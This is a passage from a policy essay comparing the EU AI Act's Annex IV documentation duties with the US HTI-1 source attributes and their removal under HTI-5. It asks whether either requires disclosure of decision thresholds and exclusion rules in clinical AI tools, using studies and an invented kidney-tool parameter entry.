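The company that develops a high-risk system, which the Act calls the provider, must write the file before it puts the system on the market and must keep it up to date. High-risk systems include many of those used in policing and justice, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists nine groups of required contents. Point 2(b) comes closest to thresholds and categories. Under it, the provider must describe:

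- the general logic of the system and its algorithms
- "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made"
- "the main classification choices"
- the goal that the developers optimised the system to reach, and how its various parameters matter
- the expected output and its quality
- any trade-offs in the technical solutions it adopted to meet the Act's requirements

Some of this wording would directly expose a hidden choice. Under such a rule, the vendor of the health-needs score would have had to state that it designed the model to predict spending. Another point covers relevant changes over a system's lifetime, so New York's laboratory would have had to record the function that dropped loci.

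The wording is much looser on thresholds. A "parameter" can be a setting such as a threshold, an input, or one of the thousands of weights a model learns in training. Under any of these meanings, Annex IV requires providers to describe the parameters' relevance but doesn't expressly require their values. The vendor of the kidney tool could describe its "main classification choices" by writing that the tool sorts patients into two groups, without giving the 0.20 threshold that separates them. Because accuracy is one of the Act's requirements, a careful provider would also explain how it balanced missed cases against false alarms. But the clause on trade-offs can be read more narrowly, and the Act doesn't require providers to report what results other thresholds would have given.

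The documentation requirements leave a similar gap for exclusion rules. Annex IV requires the provider to describe how it cleaned its training data, for example by detecting outliers. That would cover the kidney tool's rule about doubled readings if the developers had applied it to the training records. If the software applies the rule only to new patients, the provider has to mention it only if the provider considers it part of the general logic or a key design choice.

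The file also describes the system as the provider delivered it. When a hospital sets its own sepsis threshold, or police chiefs lower the threshold for face searches, the provider's file doesn't change. The Act calls these organisations deployers and gives them duties of their own, such as human oversight, but it doesn't require them to keep a file like the provider's with reasons for each setting.

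National authorities and the bodies that check some products before sale can read the file. The provider must keep it available for ten years, and officials who obtain it must protect trade secrets. Deployers receive a shorter document, the instructions for use, which must cover the system's accuracy, its known limits and how to interpret its output. A hospital could learn from the instructions that a tool finds 80% of cases, but the reasons for choosing that balance between missed cases and false alarms would stay in the file, which only officials can request. People affected by certain decisions can ask the deployer to explain the system's role but have no right to see the file.

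These duties were to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment passed in 2026 moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Until then, nobody can know how much detail authorities will accept under "main classification choices".

### The source attributes in US health records

The American requirement comes from HTI-1, a rule issued by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department. The rule sets standards for certified record software, which hospitals need to take part in some Medicare programmes (ONC, 2024). *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes the rule as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records.

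Developers had to supply 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool that came with their software. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists the tool's intended use, target patients, known risks, training data and external validation among them. Others covered who had paid for the tool, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the list to a nutrition label. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks and, according to Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach*, submit for publication a summary of how they did so.

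The list had a wider audience than the EU file, because hospital staff could open it in the software they already used. But none of the 31 attributes covers the threshold, who chose it or why. One is a description of the value the tool produces, which should reveal that a "risk" score is a forecast of spending. Another covers which patients the developer included in the training data and which it left out, but none covers which of a new patient's readings the tool ignores. A developer that reported sensitivity would have had good reason to mention a threshold, since sensitivity means little without one.

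This weakness affects the rule's main forecast benefit. In 2024 ONC estimated that the rule could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, because hospitals would choose more sensitive models. But a hospital can make any model more sensitive by lowering its threshold, and a model's results also depend on the definition of sepsis, as the tests of Epic's model showed. To compare two vendors' models, a hospital would need results for both at a stated threshold and under the same definition. The attributes did not guarantee that results would meet either condition.

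### Why ONC removed them

ONC proposed dropping the source attributes in December 2025, less than a year after hospitals first had access to them. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that developers had told it most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC also had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed an attribute, or that the requirement had led a hospital to remove an untested algorithm or test one on local data. It had found no research showing the benefits it had predicted.

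Developers of health record software had also complained that they faced strict rules while other technology companies selling similar AI did not. ONC acknowledged that it lacked the legal authority to treat them all alike. It added that President Trump had revoked the executive orders on AI and racial equity it had cited when adopting HTI-1, and that a newer order called for removing barriers to AI development.

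The proposal, called HTI-5, drew more than 6,400 public comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association wanted ONC to keep the requirement unchanged. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2026) warned that unclear information about AI tools could undermine clinicians' trust and raise liability costs. It suggested that if the requirement needed changing, ONC should develop a version based on each tool's risk and hold developers accountable.

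ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. The agency had proposed removing 34 certification criteria, but it dropped 20 of those removals and kept all the privacy and security criteria. But National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) confirms that the source attributes and the risk-management duties are among the requirements that end on 28 December. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health record software, welcomed several of the changes while still studying the rule.

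*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) explains that the headline saving is the present value of $108.1 million a year. That figure covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show how much the source attributes cost. ONC's published reasons don't compare a cost for the attributes with a measured benefit.

ONC's strongest point is that supporters had no evidence of benefit. Its claim that nobody used the attributes is weaker. A hospital committee that checks an attribute before buying a tool has no reason to publish that it did, so we would expect a lack of public evidence after one year even if committees were using the attributes. Record software can log which screens users open, and ONC could have asked developers for those counts. It relied largely on what it was told by developers, who were paying to comply.

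According to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on Nonalgorithmic, a doctor's blog about medical AI, a large majority of commenters opposed the removal. Some argued that the main audience had always been the teams that buy, govern and check a hospital's software, not clinicians. This is a good answer to the complaint that doctors are too busy, but evidence that those teams had used the attributes to change anything is still missing.

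From 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it in its contract. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports objections from hospitals and clinicians that this moves the work of vetting AI onto them. ONC may return to the subject in its next rule, HTI-6. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) says ONC expects developers to invest their savings in new technology instead of cutting prices, so hospitals may pay the same for software while doing more of the vetting themselves.

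A hospital can start from the *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, which anyone may reuse. It adapts a one-page label that Duke University's health innovation institute (DIHI) first made for its own sepsis model. The hospital could add the threshold and the reasons for choosing it, then require the vendor to complete the label again after each update.

### Whether anyone completes or uses such documents

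It is easier to study whether documentation is complete than whether people use it. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) compared the documents for 12 of Epic's prediction models with 220 items drawn from 15 reporting guidelines. The documents covered fewer than half of the items that applied. No law required these items at the time, so the study shows what a large vendor told its customers voluntarily.

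*Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined a much larger collection of model cards, the short documents that developers publish with their models, in this case on the sharing site Hugging Face. Developers were most likely to complete the section on training and much less likely to complete those on limitations and evaluation, where a reader would look for the effect of a threshold. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found that this was moderately associated with more downloads. A download doesn't show that anyone read the card or that it changed how they used the model.

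*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence about the use of documentation. In a 2023 survey, 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to have made these checks. Many hospitals therefore had staff who could have used good documentation, but those least able to test a tool are probably also least able to negotiate for information about it. The survey predates the source attributes, so it can't show whether they helped.

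Records of what happens after a tool gives its output can reveal things that its documentation doesn't. Medicare is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas, Nonalgorithmic reports, the software approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the total to 84%. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the software had not. The companies running the tests earn part of their income from savings on denied care, which gives them a reason to prefer a high threshold for approval. The public learned these figures only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. The figures don't show what the threshold was or whether the clinicians were right, but a 58% reversal rate would be a good reason to investigate both.

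### What voluntary instruments ask for

Voluntary checklists are more explicit about thresholds than either law. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed model cards with a "decision thresholds" entry, where developers state what the thresholds are and why they chose them. It suggested that digital cards should ideally have a slider so that readers can see how performance changes at other thresholds.

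STARD-AI, published in 2025, is a checklist for studies that measure the accuracy of diagnostic AI. It extends the STARD checklist, under which researchers should define and justify a test's cut-offs or result categories, and state whether they set them in advance or while exploring the data. Readers can then tell whether the researchers chose a threshold on the same data they tested it on, as in the Swiss breast-screening study. But the checklist applies to published studies, and a hospital may later use the tool at another threshold.

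Some tools make value judgements without any threshold that anyone could list. Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues proposed a label for these tools, Values In the Model, in the journal NEJM AI in 2026. In one example, a 60-year-old man has lower back pain. A system set up by a hospital that earns money from each scan recommends an MRI, while a system tuned by an insurer recommends waiting. Either recommendation can be medically defensible. The label would state whether a system tends towards intervention or caution, and whether its developer deliberately tuned it that way.

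To find these tendencies, testers would give the system a large set of invented cases in which values conflict, and compare its choices with those of patients, doctors, insurers and others. The full set doesn't exist yet, but the proposal includes a small demonstration in which 14 language models considered whether to feed a woman with anorexia against her will. Their answers ranged from forced feeding to respecting her refusal, and clinicians were also divided, almost evenly. For a tool that does have a threshold, stating the number of false alarms accepted per missed case would be more precise than using a word such as "cautious".

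### One parameter entry

The table shows an invented entry for the kidney tool. The hospital tested the vendor's rule about doubled readings on 20,000 past patients and changed it. The last two columns show whether Annex IV or the HTI-1 attributes would require each field.

| Field | Invented entry | EU technical file | HTI-1 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Rule for leaving out creatinine readings | Yes, if it is a key design choice | No |
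| Value | Leave out a reading more than three times the previous one | Not expressly | No |
| Origin | Vendor's default was two times; the hospital changed it on 3 March 2027 | Partly: development methods and third-party tools | Partly: the developer's name |
| Approver | Clinical safety committee | No, although someone must sign test reports | No |
| Reason | Accepts up to four false alarms to avoid one missed case, like the alert threshold of 0.20 | Yes, if it is a key design choice | No |
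| Tested effect of other values | Two times: 24 ill patients missed, 3 false alarms. Three times: 7 and 12. No rule: 0 and 41 | No | No |
| Next review | 3 March 2028, or after any software update | No date, but a monitoring plan | Partly: how often the developer monitors and updates the tool |

The counts cover only errors caused by the rule or by faulty readings that it let through. Someone outside the committee can use them to check its reasoning. Changing the limit from two times to three finds 17 more ill patients and adds nine false alarms, which is clearly worthwhile if one missed case is as bad as four false alarms. Removing the rule would find seven more patients and add 29 false alarms, or slightly over four for each patient found. A doctor who thinks a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm can see that she should argue for removing the rule.

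Neither law requires the approver's name or the tested effect of other values, the two fields that would do most to get an implicit choice reviewed. The vendor's EU file would still describe the default of two times, because the hospital made this change itself. The hospital therefore has to keep the entry, as a screening service would after reviewing its own threshold.

### Trade secrets and gaming

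Companies that commented on HTI-1 feared that it would expose trade secrets, but ONC replied that it saw no new risk to proprietary information. That seems right for most parameter entries. A competitor can't rebuild a sepsis model from an alert threshold of 25, and Epic already recommends that value to its customers. AlphaMissense's developers published its thresholds and every score. An unusual exclusion rule might be worth more to a rival, but a hospital could read it under a confidentiality agreement. If a company won't tell even its customers which evidence its tool ignores, it is asking them to take responsibility for results they can't check.

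People who know a threshold may game it by changing their behaviour to stay on the convenient side. The risk depends on who controls the evidence. A woman having a mammogram can't adjust her score, but if software approves back surgery only after six weeks of physiotherapy, a doctor who knows this may write "six weeks" for a patient who had five. Even if a bank keeps its limit secret, a fraudster can learn it by trying many small card payments.

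The Home Office and the police chiefs did not tell journalists the threshold for UK face searches. The case for keeping it secret is weak. A suspect can cover his face to avoid cameras without knowing whether the threshold is 0.80 or 0.85, and he can't see his score and adjust his appearance until it falls below the threshold. Where there is a real danger that people will game the threshold, the organisation can show the exact value to the experts and regulators who need it and publish only the error rates.

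### Paperwork, and who should see it

A hospital with 20 predictive tools would have had 620 source attributes to read. At five minutes each, that would take about 52 hours, which is manageable for a committee over a year but not for a doctor on a night shift. Longer documents would make this worse, as with death certificates. A hospital could ask for full entries only for choices that change a meaningful number of results when varied. It would have to run that test itself or make the vendor run it, since a vendor that decides alone which choices matter could leave out the awkward ones.

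Giving the file only to a regulator has some advantages, because a regulator can compare many vendors, order tests and read secrets that a company would never show a customer. But officials usually examine a file before a product goes on sale or after something has gone wrong, not when a doctor is reading the result for one patient. The doctor doesn't need most of the file, only the few facts that could change what she does next.

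In the kidney example, the screen showed "low risk" in green. It could have shown "No alert. Score 0.14, alert at 0.20. One creatinine reading left out as a possible error", with a link to the parameter entries. She would have seen that the patient was fairly close to the threshold, opened the omitted reading and probably ordered another blood test. She could not have learned from the EU's technical file or the 31 attributes that the software had left out this patient's reading.
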